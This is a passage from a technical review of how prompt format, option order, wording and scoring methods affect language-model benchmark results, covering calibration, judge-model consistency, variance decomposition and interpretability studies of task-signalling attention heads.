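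In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, about 62% of the answers belong to one class. With the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, Holtzman and colleagues got 58.5% accuracy from raw probability and 53.5% from their ratio. A scoring method that ignored the question and always chose the more common answer got 62.2%. The model could barely do the task, so a bias that happened to favor the more common answer gave higher accuracy than the model's use of the question.

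Calibration can also add error when there is little bias left to remove. With eight examples, it lowered the largest GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2 from 95.6% to 95.3%. In *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022), contextual calibration lowered the open model BLOOM's accuracy on one dataset from 78.6% to 75.8%, although it raised the average over all the datasets.

The usual calibration methods correct the probabilities of single-token labels. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found these methods insufficient for longer labels and proposed adjusting each label's probability for its length before calibrating. All of these methods need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

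### Option letters and positions

In a multiple-choice question, the answer classes are the option letters. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and moved all the correct answers to the same letter, trying each letter in turn. On the MMLU exam, LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when every correct answer was A and 41.2% when every correct answer was D. GPT-3.5 did best with C (74.2%) and worst with D (60.9%), so different models favoured different letters.

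A model that prefers answer A could be favoring the letter or the first position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters while leaving the options in place, and then removed the letters. They grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer and measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this bias was 5.5 points originally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. They concluded that most of the bias came from the letters and that position had a less regular effect. But removing the letters also changes the task, because the model must then write out an option or each option must be scored separately.

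In the same experiments, changing only the format of the option labels, from "A" to "(A)", raised the measure of bias from 5.5 to 8.1 points, while overall accuracy fell slightly, from 67.2% to 66.5%. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order didn't reduce the bias.

The standard remedy is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders and average the probabilities for each option. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough for every option to appear once at every letter. Zheng and colleagues proposed a method called PriDe that needs less computation. It rotates the options on only a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and averages the log-probability of each letter over the rotations. Since every option has appeared at every letter, the contributions of the options cancel out, which leaves an estimate of the model's preference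 for each letter. PriDe then divides the letter probabilities on all the other questions by this estimate. The method is contextual calibration with real questions in place of "N/A", and it works without knowing the correct answers.

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested these remedies on 12 benchmarks and 41 open models from 2024 and 2025, with up to 72 billion parameters. On a question about the type of energy a radiator gives off, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered A under all four rotations of the options, choosing heat, electrical, solar and light in turn. In the three rotations where it was wrong, the correct answer still had a probability between 0.32 and 0.44, so a modest preference for A was enough to determine its answer.

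Such changes were most common where the top two options were close. When a question whose answer changed with the order is paired with one whose answer didn't, the first has the smaller gap about 85% of the time. More accurate models also changed their answers less. The table gives averages for benchmarks with at least three options. The second method runs each question with the options in the given order and in reverse, then multiplies each option's two probabilities.

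| Correction | Accuracy gap between best and worst letter | Pairs of models whose ranking depends on option order | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – |
| Given order and reverse | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points |
| PriDe, then both orders | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points |

PriDe nearly halved the gap between letters but left the share of questions with unstable answers almost unchanged. If every question had the same letter bias, subtracting it would make the answers agree under every order. Either the bias varies from question to question or PriDe's estimate of it is too rough, and Ok and colleagues didn't determine which. A uniform shift is therefore only a first approximation. Asking in both orders made answers more stable, partly because models more often chose the same wrong option under every rotation.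 The share of questions on which they did so rose by 6.2 points, more than accuracy did.

### Position bias in models of 2026

Several studies from 2026 attribute more of the bias to position than Zheng and colleagues did. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models the answer options from legal exam questions without the questions, and found a bias that depended mainly on position and secondarily on the letters. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) used lists of up to 160 options. Most models' choices clustered near the beginning of the list, even when the numbering ran backwards. These findings may not conflict with those of Zheng and colleagues, since a list of 160 options is a very different prompt from a four-option exam question.

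The strongest models have less of this bias. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) had models choose among candidate answers to questions about videos. GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse, recent models from OpenAI and Meta, showed no statistically significant preference for the first option. Models still avoided the last option in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark. Among models tested on the same benchmark, the more accurate ones tended to avoid it less. A model may behave differently when it sorts texts into fixed categories instead of choosing among candidate answers.

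### Questions without a right answer

If bias decides close cases, it should matter most where the input gives little reason to prefer one answer, so opinion questions are a natural test. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of factual questions with three sets about beliefs and values, including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. They used models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) and changed the prompts in seven ways. They measured consistency as the share of prompt variants that give the most common answer to a question. For example, five matching answers out of six give a consistency of 0.83.

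| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

The figures for option order may be unreliable. Kamal and colleagues describe translating substituted labels back to the original options, but they don't describe doing the same after shuffling. If they compared letters, a model that always chose the same opinion would look inconsistent, because that opinion would have a different letter each time. Without option order, the averages are 0.910 for factual questions and 0.863 for belief questions, so the gap shrinks from about 6 points to 5.

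The result for format doesn't have this problem. Changing separators, spacing and capitalization lowered consistency on belief questions much more than paraphrasing did, and the difference between the two kinds of question was 13 points. Weak evidence would explain this, since a small change in the prompt can switch the answer when two answers are almost equally probable. Kamal and colleagues suggest instead that models treat labels and layout as cues about how to respond. The scales may contribute too, because moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a full change of answer. Human respondents also react to the order of options, but in a survey of models, one answer under one format is poor evidence of a stable opinion.

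### The same accuracy with different counts

Many people who use a language model to sort texts care more about the totals, such as the share of posts that are complaints, than about each text. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether those totals are right. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 posts are complaints, and that a model labels all 1,000 under two formats with these invented results.

| | Format A | Format B |
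|---|---|---|
| Complaints found | 320 | 240 |
| Complaints missed | 80 | 160 |
| Other posts labelled as complaints | 120 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Share labelled as complaints | 44% | 28% |

Accuracy depends on the sum of false positives and false negatives, while the error in the estimated share depends on their difference. A shift in class bias that adds errors of one kind and removes as many of the other leaves accuracy unchanged, but it can move the estimated share by 16 points, enough to make a common problem look fairly uncommon.

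Averaging can also hide a bias in comparisons. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined older models that judged pairs of texts. Across 27 runs, the rate at which the judge picked the first text ranged from 11% to 92%. If a judge always picks the first text but sees each pair in both orders, each side gets exactly half of the wins, so the judge appears impartial.

The same cancellation happens in real annotation. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026), three open models with 7 billion parameters labelled tweets. One of them, Zephyr, labelled 43.0% of a sample as hate speech. This matched the true share only because the 31.6% of hateful tweets it missed were offset by the 23.9% of other tweets it wrongly flagged. Of the tweets about abortion, 67.5% opposed it, but another model's estimates ranged from 37.1% to 53.9% across four prompts. Those prompts differed in their instructions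 and in whether the model could reason before answering, so the range doesn't measure the effect of layout.

The bias doesn't always run in the direction the GPT-3 results suggest. *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025) removed the examples labelled "Unknown" from a few-shot prompt, and the model then answered "Unknown" more often, although majority-label bias would predict the opposite. Accuracy rose slightly, so anyone tracking only accuracy would have missed the change in the answers. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), models labelling Bengali social media posts overused "Other" and "neutral". They applied the sarcasm label a quarter as often as human annotators did and the hate label a fifth as often, which matters because researchers often want to count rare categories like these.

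A hand-labelled sample can correct the total. If m is the share of true complaints that the model misses and a is the share of other posts that it wrongly flags, then

true share = (labelled share − a) / (1 − m − a)

For format B, m is 0.40 and a is 0.067, which gives (0.28 − 0.067) / 0.533 = 0.40, the correct figure. The two rates apply to one model under one format, so a new layout requires a new check. They must also be the same for every group in a comparison. If a model misses a larger share of complaints from younger writers, a single correction for the whole corpus will still understate how much younger writers complain. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes the general point that errors correlated with the variables under study bias a regression, however small the average error is.

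There is also a risk that researchers will choose a prompt for the result it gives. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites a replication of 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science studies, in which a few paraphrases of the prompt could make any result statistically significant. Those paraphrases changed the wording, but a researcher could try different layouts in the same way. Fixing the format before looking at the results, and publishing it with them, would guard against this.

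## How much sensitivity is a scoring error, and how much remains

A shift in class bias changes a model's answers. But measured accuracy can also change when only the form of the answers changes, because a scoring program may miss correct answers in an unexpected form. A better scorer would remove that kind of sensitivity without any change to the model. Researchers disagree about how much sensitivity would remain, and about whether a correct answer in the wrong form should count as correct.

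### The case for a scoring error

In September 2025, Hua and colleagues argued that most of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. Four of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral), and three were small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). GPT-4o produced the templates by paraphrasing an original prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the templates differ in the option labels ("[A]", "Option 1"), the instruction and the requested form of reply, so they mix changes in format with changes in wording.

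The researchers scored the models in two ways. The conventional way was likelihood scoring for multiple-choice questions and fixed extraction or matching rules for open ones. For the second, they gave a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the tested model's written reply, and asked whether the reply matched the correct answer. This task only requires recognizing that "I have chosen option C" and "[C]" are the same choice, which takes no knowledge of science.

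On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science test, Gemma 2's accuracy with likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each template and averaged the Spearman correlation over all pairs of templates. This correlation is 1 if the models rank in the same order under both templates and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

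| Benchmark | Models ranked | Conventional scoring | Judge with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (books and film scripts) | 1 open, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

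With only four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so an average of 0.50 on GPQA Diamond means the order still changed a good deal between templates, even with the judge. Adding the three commercial models raises the average to 0.90, probably because they are much stronger than the open ones under any template.

The templates suggest why likelihood scoring did so badly. One specifies a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]", so the natural first token of the reply is "I". A scorer that compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D at that position is comparing tokens the model is unlikely to produce there.

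The multiple-choice comparison, however, changes more than the scorer. Under likelihood scoring the model writes nothing, while the judge reads a written reply in which the model may have worked through the question first, so some of the added stability could come from the writing. The open-ended benchmarks are a cleaner test because both methods score written answers. On NarrativeQA, the conventional score counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years". Replacing this score with the judge raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.87, so the scoring was clearly at fault. On MATH, the conventional scorer is also rule-based, but it simplifies algebraic expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, and its results were as stable as the judge's.

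Hua and colleagues repeated the test on two older models to see whether sensitivity was a real flaw that had been fixed in newer ones. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, scoring with the judge cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. They concluded that the variability had been an artifact all along. This result casts doubt on some of the large spreads that Sclar and colleagues measured on LLaMA-2 with likelihood scoring. But it doesn't account for all of them, because FormatSpread searches hundreds of formats for the best and the worst, and a set of 12 templates could easily miss both.

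### When a program has to read the answer

*Format Sensitivity Index* varied the output format requested from four open models on seven question-answering tasks. It put the same questions into five wrappers, or templates, each requesting a different format: the bare answer; a JSON object with the single key "answer" and no Markdown (the markup that chat programs use for headings and code); lines of labelled fields with markers around them; lines of labelled fields without markers; and some reasoning followed by an answer line. Each model answered 200 questions per task five times under each wrapper.

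The table gives the difference between the best and worst wrapper, averaged over the seven tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Range of accuracy | Range of parseability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.024 | 0.003 |

Qwen's range is small enough to be due to chance. Phi-4's very large range comes largely from its tendency to open outputs with a code fence, the row of backticks that marks a block of code in Markdown. It did this in 85.3% of its outputs under the JSON wrapper. The scoring program could extract an answer from only 2.8% of its outputs under that wrapper, and accuracy was 0.7%.

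Parseability and accuracy had a correlation of 0.825 across all combinations of model, task and wrapper. After allowing for differences between models, tasks and wrappers, a 10-point fall in parseability went with a fall of about 8 points in accuracy. Some relation is inevitable because the program marks every unreadable output as wrong, but the size of the effect means that the wrappers changed scores mainly by making answers unreadable and much less by making readable answers wrong.

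The test itself may have caused some of the unreadable answers. It cut off every reply after 24 tokens, which is fewer than 24 words, so a model that followed the reasoning wrapper could easily run out of room before reaching its answer line. For multiple-choice tasks, the program also took the first letter from A to E as the answer, so it might have read a reply that began with the article "A" as choosing option A. The study also padded the prompts with whitespace to keep their lengths similar, which changed their layout.

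Whether Phi-4 failed under the JSON wrapper depends on what the score is for. If it is meant to measure whether the model can answer science questions, counting an answer as wrong because of its code fence is a scoring error. But a company that passes each reply straight to a JSON parser would get an error most of the time. Phi-4 also did not follow the prompt, which explicitly ruled out Markdown.

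This kind of failure is real but often easy to fix, since a line of code can strip the fence before parsing. Many commercial services also have a structured-output mode, which at each step allows only tokens that keep the output valid, so a code fence can't occur. *Format Sensitivity Index* didn't test such modes. Fixes like these wouldn't have helped with the older GPT-4 model that He and colleagues tested on programming problems, because under JSON it usually stopped before writing any code. Better software can recover the right answer if it is somewhere in the output, but otherwise the format has left the user with a worse result.

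### Judge models are sensitive too

A judge model used in place of fixed rules may itself score inconsistently. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation (0.95 and 0.96) and most of the standard deviations barely changed. The exception was the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash itself, which had a standard deviation of 0.5 points with the GPT judge and 2.0 points with the Gemini judge. Variation in the judge can therefore be larger than variation in the model under test, at least when the latter is tiny. Hua and colleagues did not vary the wording of the judge's instructions.

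Judges are less consistent when they have no correct answer to compare with. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two wordings of one instruction. They also repeated each prompt unchanged, because a judge's answers may vary even then, and measured the effect of rewording as the agreement across identical repeats minus the agreement across wordings. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18 points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, 6 points when they judged whether a statement was true, and 3 to 5 points when they chose between two texts. Nearly three-fifths of the loss on coherence disappeared when the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", so much of it came from small shifts along the scale.

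In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two responses, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair. In a smaller test of ten questions, switching to an equivalent prompt template changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the 20 cases. Yagubyan had picked responses of similar quality, which makes this a hard test, and the sample of 20 is very small.

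These results barely weaken Hua and colleagues' argument, because checking a reply against a known answer is much easier than judging quality. They matter more for benchmarks of essays or advice, which have no reference answer and where a change in the score could come from the model or the judge.

### Answers that flip while accuracy stays level

Hua and colleagues also had three students compare written replies with the correct answers for 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. The replies came from Gemma 2 for the multiple-choice benchmarks and from GPT-4.1-mini for the others. Overall, the students' verdicts agreed well with the judge's. The table shows how often a question had the same verdict, right or wrong, under every template.

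| Benchmark | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

Hua and colleagues read these figures as evidence that templates hardly matter, but the same figures can equally be read as evidence that some sensitivity is real. For 27% of the questions, and almost half of those in GPQA Diamond, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, even though the scoring didn't use likelihoods or matching rules. On MATH, the templates also came with different worked examples, which could explain some of the changes there.

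A question counts toward the 27% even if only one of the 12 templates gives a different result, so the chance that switching from one template to another flips an answer is lower. Two randomly chosen templates would disagree on between 4.5% of all questions, if every question in that group had exactly one odd template, and about 15%, if every one were right under six templates and wrong under six.

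Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of only half a point, yet 14% of the questions flipped. Both can be true because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions, that 140 of them are a coin toss under each template, and that the rest never change. The standard deviation of accuracy is then

√(140 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 1,000 ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6 points. So a steady accuracy of this kind is just what one would see if one question in seven were unstable. Someone who compares models on a benchmark can live with that. Someone who relies on the answer to one particular question may not be able to.

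### Splitting the variance

To measure flips directly, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) divides the variation in a model's results into a part due to the questions and a part due to the prompts. For example, two models might each answer four questions under four formats and get three right under each format.

| | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Format 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
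| Model A gets wrong | question 4 | question 4 | question 4 | question 4 |
| Model B gets wrong | question 1 | question 2 | question 3 | question 4 |

Both models have 75% accuracy under every format, so each has a spread of zero. But switching formats always changes two of Model B's answers and none of Model A's.

Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The law of total variance gives

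Var(Y) = (variance between questions of their average score) + (average variance within a question across formats).

For both models, 12 of the 16 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Model A's questions have average scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The variance of those averages is 0.1875, and there is no variance within any question. Model B's questions all have an average score of 0.75, so there is no variance between them, and the variance within each is 0.1875. Romanou and colleagues call the within-question share of the total variance the brittleness score, which is 0 for Model A and 1 for Model B.

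They applied this to eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They changed the prompts by garbling words with typos, splits or stray spaces, padding the text with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks, adding material such as a persona, or paraphrasing the question. These changes accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variance came from the prompts, while on the other four benchmarks, including ARC, most of it came from the questions.

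These shares are hard to interpret without the accuracy. If a question is right under a proportion q of the prompts, two prompts drawn at random disagree on it with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance within that question. The expected rate of disagreement is therefore

2 × (prompt share) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

A model with 75% accuracy and a prompt share of 25% would give inconsistent answers on about 9% of questions, and one with 65% accuracy and a 50% share would do so on 23%. But a model with 95% accuracy and the same 50% share would do so on fewer than 5%. A high share can simply mean that few questions are reliably hard for the model. This may be why MMLU, on which many models now do well, looks so sensitive to prompt format.

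The prompt share is also an upper limit. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so the share includes any variation that would have occurred with an identical prompt. This variation can be considerable when a model samples its answers at random. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, five runs of the same question in the same wrapper produced more than one answer 42% of the time. Brittlebench used settings that should reduce this variation, but without repeated runs we can't tell by how much. The share also depends on which changes were made to the prompts, since harsher ones would raise it.

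### Unreadable answers in Brittlebench

The problem that Hua and colleagues raised also applies to Brittlebench. The model is asked to put its choice in an answer tag, and the scoring program reads only the text inside it. Romanou and colleagues don't report how many outputs had no readable tag.

Some models seem to have produced many outputs with no readable answer. With worked examples in the prompt and five quotation marks at each end, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 10.7% on the six benchmarks, while guessing would give a little over 20%. A model that was merely confused should still do about as well as guessing, so many of Llama's outputs probably contained no readable answer. Even without the quotation marks, it averaged only 33.1% with worked examples.

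The results on open-ended tasks look worse. In Brittlebench, Llama-3.3-70B scored 53.8% on the unchanged prompts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% for the same model on a sample of 100 GSM8K problems. Brittlebench's scorer therefore probably missed many correct answers even on the unchanged prompts. Qwen-32B's score fell from 65.1% to 20.5% with padding, but the score alone can't show whether the padding affected the model's mathematics or where it wrote its answer.

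Romanou and colleagues inspected outputs on the HumanEval programming problems and found a failure that no scorer could fix. When the prompt contained split words, the models copied the splits into their code and wrote things like "numbe r". The program's logic was often still right, but a user who ran it would get an error. Garbled words lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%.

### Layout and wording kept apart

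The 23 October 2026 revision of Brittlebench reports a headline performance drop of up to about 21%, compared with 12% in the first version. Both figures are worst cases and combine changes to layout with changes to wording. The next table separates three groups of changes. Each entry is the largest drop that any change in the group caused, in points of average accuracy over the six multiple-choice benchmarks, without worked examples.

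| Model | Padding | Word-level noise | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.87 | 6.49 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 0.77 | 9.32 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.41 | 7.54 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.47 | 8.50 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.65 | 7.49 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.61 | 9.42 | 0.00 |

Padding changes only layout, and it affects the commercial models far less than the small open ones. Opus 4.5's 1.87-point drop came from adding quotation marks, while adding spaces or line breaks raised its score by 1.5 and 1.0 points. GPT-5 lost 0.8 points with quotation marks and gained 0.8 with spaces. Such small changes in both directions look more like noise than a weakness, although the averages could hide larger effects on single benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the benchmarks, the 95% interval for GPT-5's padding drop ran from 0 to 10.9 points.

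Word-level noise hurt all the models by similar amounts, with the best commercial ones losing 6 to 9 points. The comparison with padding is a little unfair because the word-level group has six kinds of change and the padding group has three, and the largest of six drops will tend to exceed the largest of three. The default typo setting also gives each word a 50% chance of being altered, so these prompts are much messier than what most people type.

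The word-level group also includes some edits that don't change the wording. Opus 4.5's largest drop, 6.49 points, came from inserting runs of up to ten spaces after randomly chosen characters. That is arguably a change of layout, but it also breaks words into pieces. Typos lowered the same model's score by 4.28 points. Putting spaces around punctuation marks leaves words whole and is closer to the kind of edit Sclar and colleagues studied. It lowered Opus 4.5's score by only 0.19 points, but GPT-5's by 3.68.

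GPT-5's results also need caution because it ran at its minimal reasoning setting to save computation. It lost around 5 points with each of the three kinds of paraphrase, while Opus 4.5 lost less than half a point with any of them. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases may help other models because the language model that wrote them made the questions more uniform.

A single change to the prompt also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Padding disturbed the order most. Without worked examples, the correlation between the rankings before and after the change was 0.63 for line breaks and 0.67 for quotation marks, compared with 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. If padding mainly makes certain models' answers unreadable, as the results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest, some of this reordering is also a scoring error.

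Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made Opus 4.5 only slightly less sensitive to typos, missing function words and runs of spaces. Asking for such reasoning raised the model's accuracy on clean prompts from 92.0% to 93.0% and cut the average drop caused by this noise from 2.79 points to 2.38. A judge model also rated the reasoning slightly lower on the noisy prompts, which may partly explain why the improvement was small, since reasoning can't help much once it starts from a misreading.

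This test excluded every question on which the program failed to extract an answer, so unreadable answers can't have caused the remaining 2.79-point loss. In the main results, the same three changes lowered Opus 4.5's score by between 4.3 and 6.5 points. Unreadable answers could explain some of the difference, but the two results aren't strictly comparable because the main results weight each benchmark equally, while this test pools the questions. Some loss still remains after the scoring problem is removed, at least for noise of this severity.

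### Synonyms and sentence structure

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested how wording alone affects the scores of 23 models on three benchmarks. They used a language model to write two new versions of each question, one with synonyms and one with rearranged grammar, such as passive sentences in place of active ones. On MMLU, synonyms lowered average accuracy by 7.72 points, and rearranged grammar lowered it by 1.64.

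The effect of synonyms is probably smaller than it looks, because the replacements didn't always preserve the meaning. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", is the established name of Maslow's theory. The synonym version changed it to "Ladder of necessities", and changed a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student might well find the new version harder. Such changes test whether a model can recognise reworded technical terms, which is a different skill from ignoring an irrelevant change.

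The rankings support this reading. On MMLU, the 23 models ranked in almost the same order with and without synonyms, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.98. Most of the stronger models lost 8 to 10 points, as they would if the questions had become harder for every model. Rankings changed more on SQuAD, where a model must find the answer in a passage, and on a set of open clinical questions.

Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop in accuracy. But two of the smallest models scored 13.3% and 25.7% before any changes, which is roughly chance or worse, so their accuracy could not fall much further. Among models that could do the task, size made little difference. The Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters lost 9.7 points, and the one with 235 billion lost 9.4.

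### Newer models

The strongest models in these layout tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. Several results from 2026 cover later models, but for wording and typing errors rather than layout.

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on four benchmarks, including GSM8K, with typing errors in 10% of the words. Replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard lowered average accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5% when the model answered without reasoning, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning set to high. Reasoning therefore increased the loss from 9.3 points to 14.7, whereas in Brittlebench it had slightly reduced the loss on Opus 4.5. Swapping two adjacent letters lowered accuracy less, by 5.0 points without reasoning and 8.7 with it. Filler such as "um" and "you know" had almost no effect on the four smaller open models that Zhu and colleagues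 studied in more detail.

Part of this loss may be another kind of scoring error. A typing error in a number usually produces another number. If a problem about 48 apples becomes one about 58 apples, the correct answer changes but the answer key doesn't, so a model that solves the new problem correctly is marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues point out that nobody can recover the original number from the altered prompt. In their analysis of open models on GSM8K, swapping characters turned a right answer into a wrong one 77% of the time when the swap was in a number and 33% of the time when it wasn't. The second figure is still high, so altered numbers explain only part of the loss, and they don't obviously explain why reasoning made GPT-5.4 do worse.

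Two recent models among the judges that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested were fairly steady on questions of fact. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the same verdict on 97.6% of statements when the instruction was reworded, and on 99.2% when it was repeated unchanged. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 96.0% and 99.0%. On the five-point coherence scale, rewording lowered agreement by 6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 18 points for Opus 4.7, so even among recent models, stability on one task does not reliably predict stability on another.

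## What changes inside the model when the prompt changes

A model that gets a question wrong under one prompt format may lack the ability to answer it, or may have the ability but fail to use it. A right answer under another format suggests that the model has the ability, but a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. To distinguish the two cases, researchers have examined the computation inside models whose weights are publicly available.

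Most language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA-2-7B). The layers contain attention heads, components that gather information from earlier tokens and add it to the current token's hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and turns the logits into probabilities.

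Sometimes the logits contain the right information, but it doesn't determine the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" to questions about validity whatever the evidence. Yet the gap between its "yes" and "no" logits ranked valid cases above invalid ones fairly well (0.887, where 1 is perfect). The model had an extreme bias toward "yes", which moving the cutoff for that gap would fix.

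### A shared signal for the task

A failure can also start earlier, if the model doesn't register clearly enough which task the prompt sets. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared instruction prompts, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with example prompts, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which don't name the task. They tested 13 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 17 simple tasks, such as giving capitals, antonyms or translations. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on antonyms could differ fourfold between prompts.

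To see what each head contributes, Yang and colleagues converted its output directly into words, as if it were the model's final hidden state. On capital-city prompts in both styles, one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced words like "cities" and "towns". They call such heads lexical task heads because the output describes the task. Other heads, which they call retrieval heads, produced the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

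A head counts as a lexical task head for a prompt style if one of its top ten words is on a prepared list for the task in at least 10% of the prompts. This rule is lenient, and the lists involve some judgment. On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were common to both styles, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly. The result is more informative for the example prompts, because a list of countries and capitals doesn't contain the word "city", which a head could copy from an instruction.

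Yang and colleagues then tested whether these heads affect the answer by using activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity on one prompt with activity recorded on others. They gave the model a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't specify a task, and inserted the heads' average output from capital-city prompts, multiplied by a scaling factor. Averaging over many countries should preserve information about the task but not about any particular capital. Accuracy rose, and outputs from the two prompt styles had similar effects. Outputs from the same heads on currency prompts didn't work. The intervention recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so for some tasks most of the performance must depend on other parts of the model.

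### What differs when a prompt fails

Prompts that led to wrong answers activated fewer of the shared heads, and did so more weakly. When the model was asked who made the Bluesmobile, the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, it sometimes gave the film's title instead of "Dodge". Yang and colleagues suggest that the task signal was too weak to overcome free association. Worked examples strengthened the signal. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active lexical task heads or the strength of their output.

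In a causal test, the lexical task heads' average output from successful prompts was inserted into runs on prompts that had failed. Scaling up this output fixed some of the failures. More retrieval heads also produced the right answer, and they contributed more to its logit. The lexical task heads therefore seem to guide the retrieval heads toward the relevant fact, such as a country's capital rather than its currency.

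This is good evidence that some failing prompts leave an existing ability unused, because the inserted signal conveyed the task, while the facts had to come from the model's own weights. But scaling can push heads outside their normal range. In a coding test, moderate scaling of the "Python" heads switched the model from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time, while stronger scaling made it repeat "Python Python". Even when a strong signal corrects an answer, the original error may have had another cause.

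Some prompts also activate a competing task. In a list of products and their makers, the pair "Hwasong-6: North Korea" could be read as a product and its maker or as a product and its country. Including this pair weakened the heads for the intended task and strengthened those for countries, and the model then gave "America" for the Bluesmobile. However, the ambiguity is in the prompt's content, so changing the example also changes the prompt's meaning.

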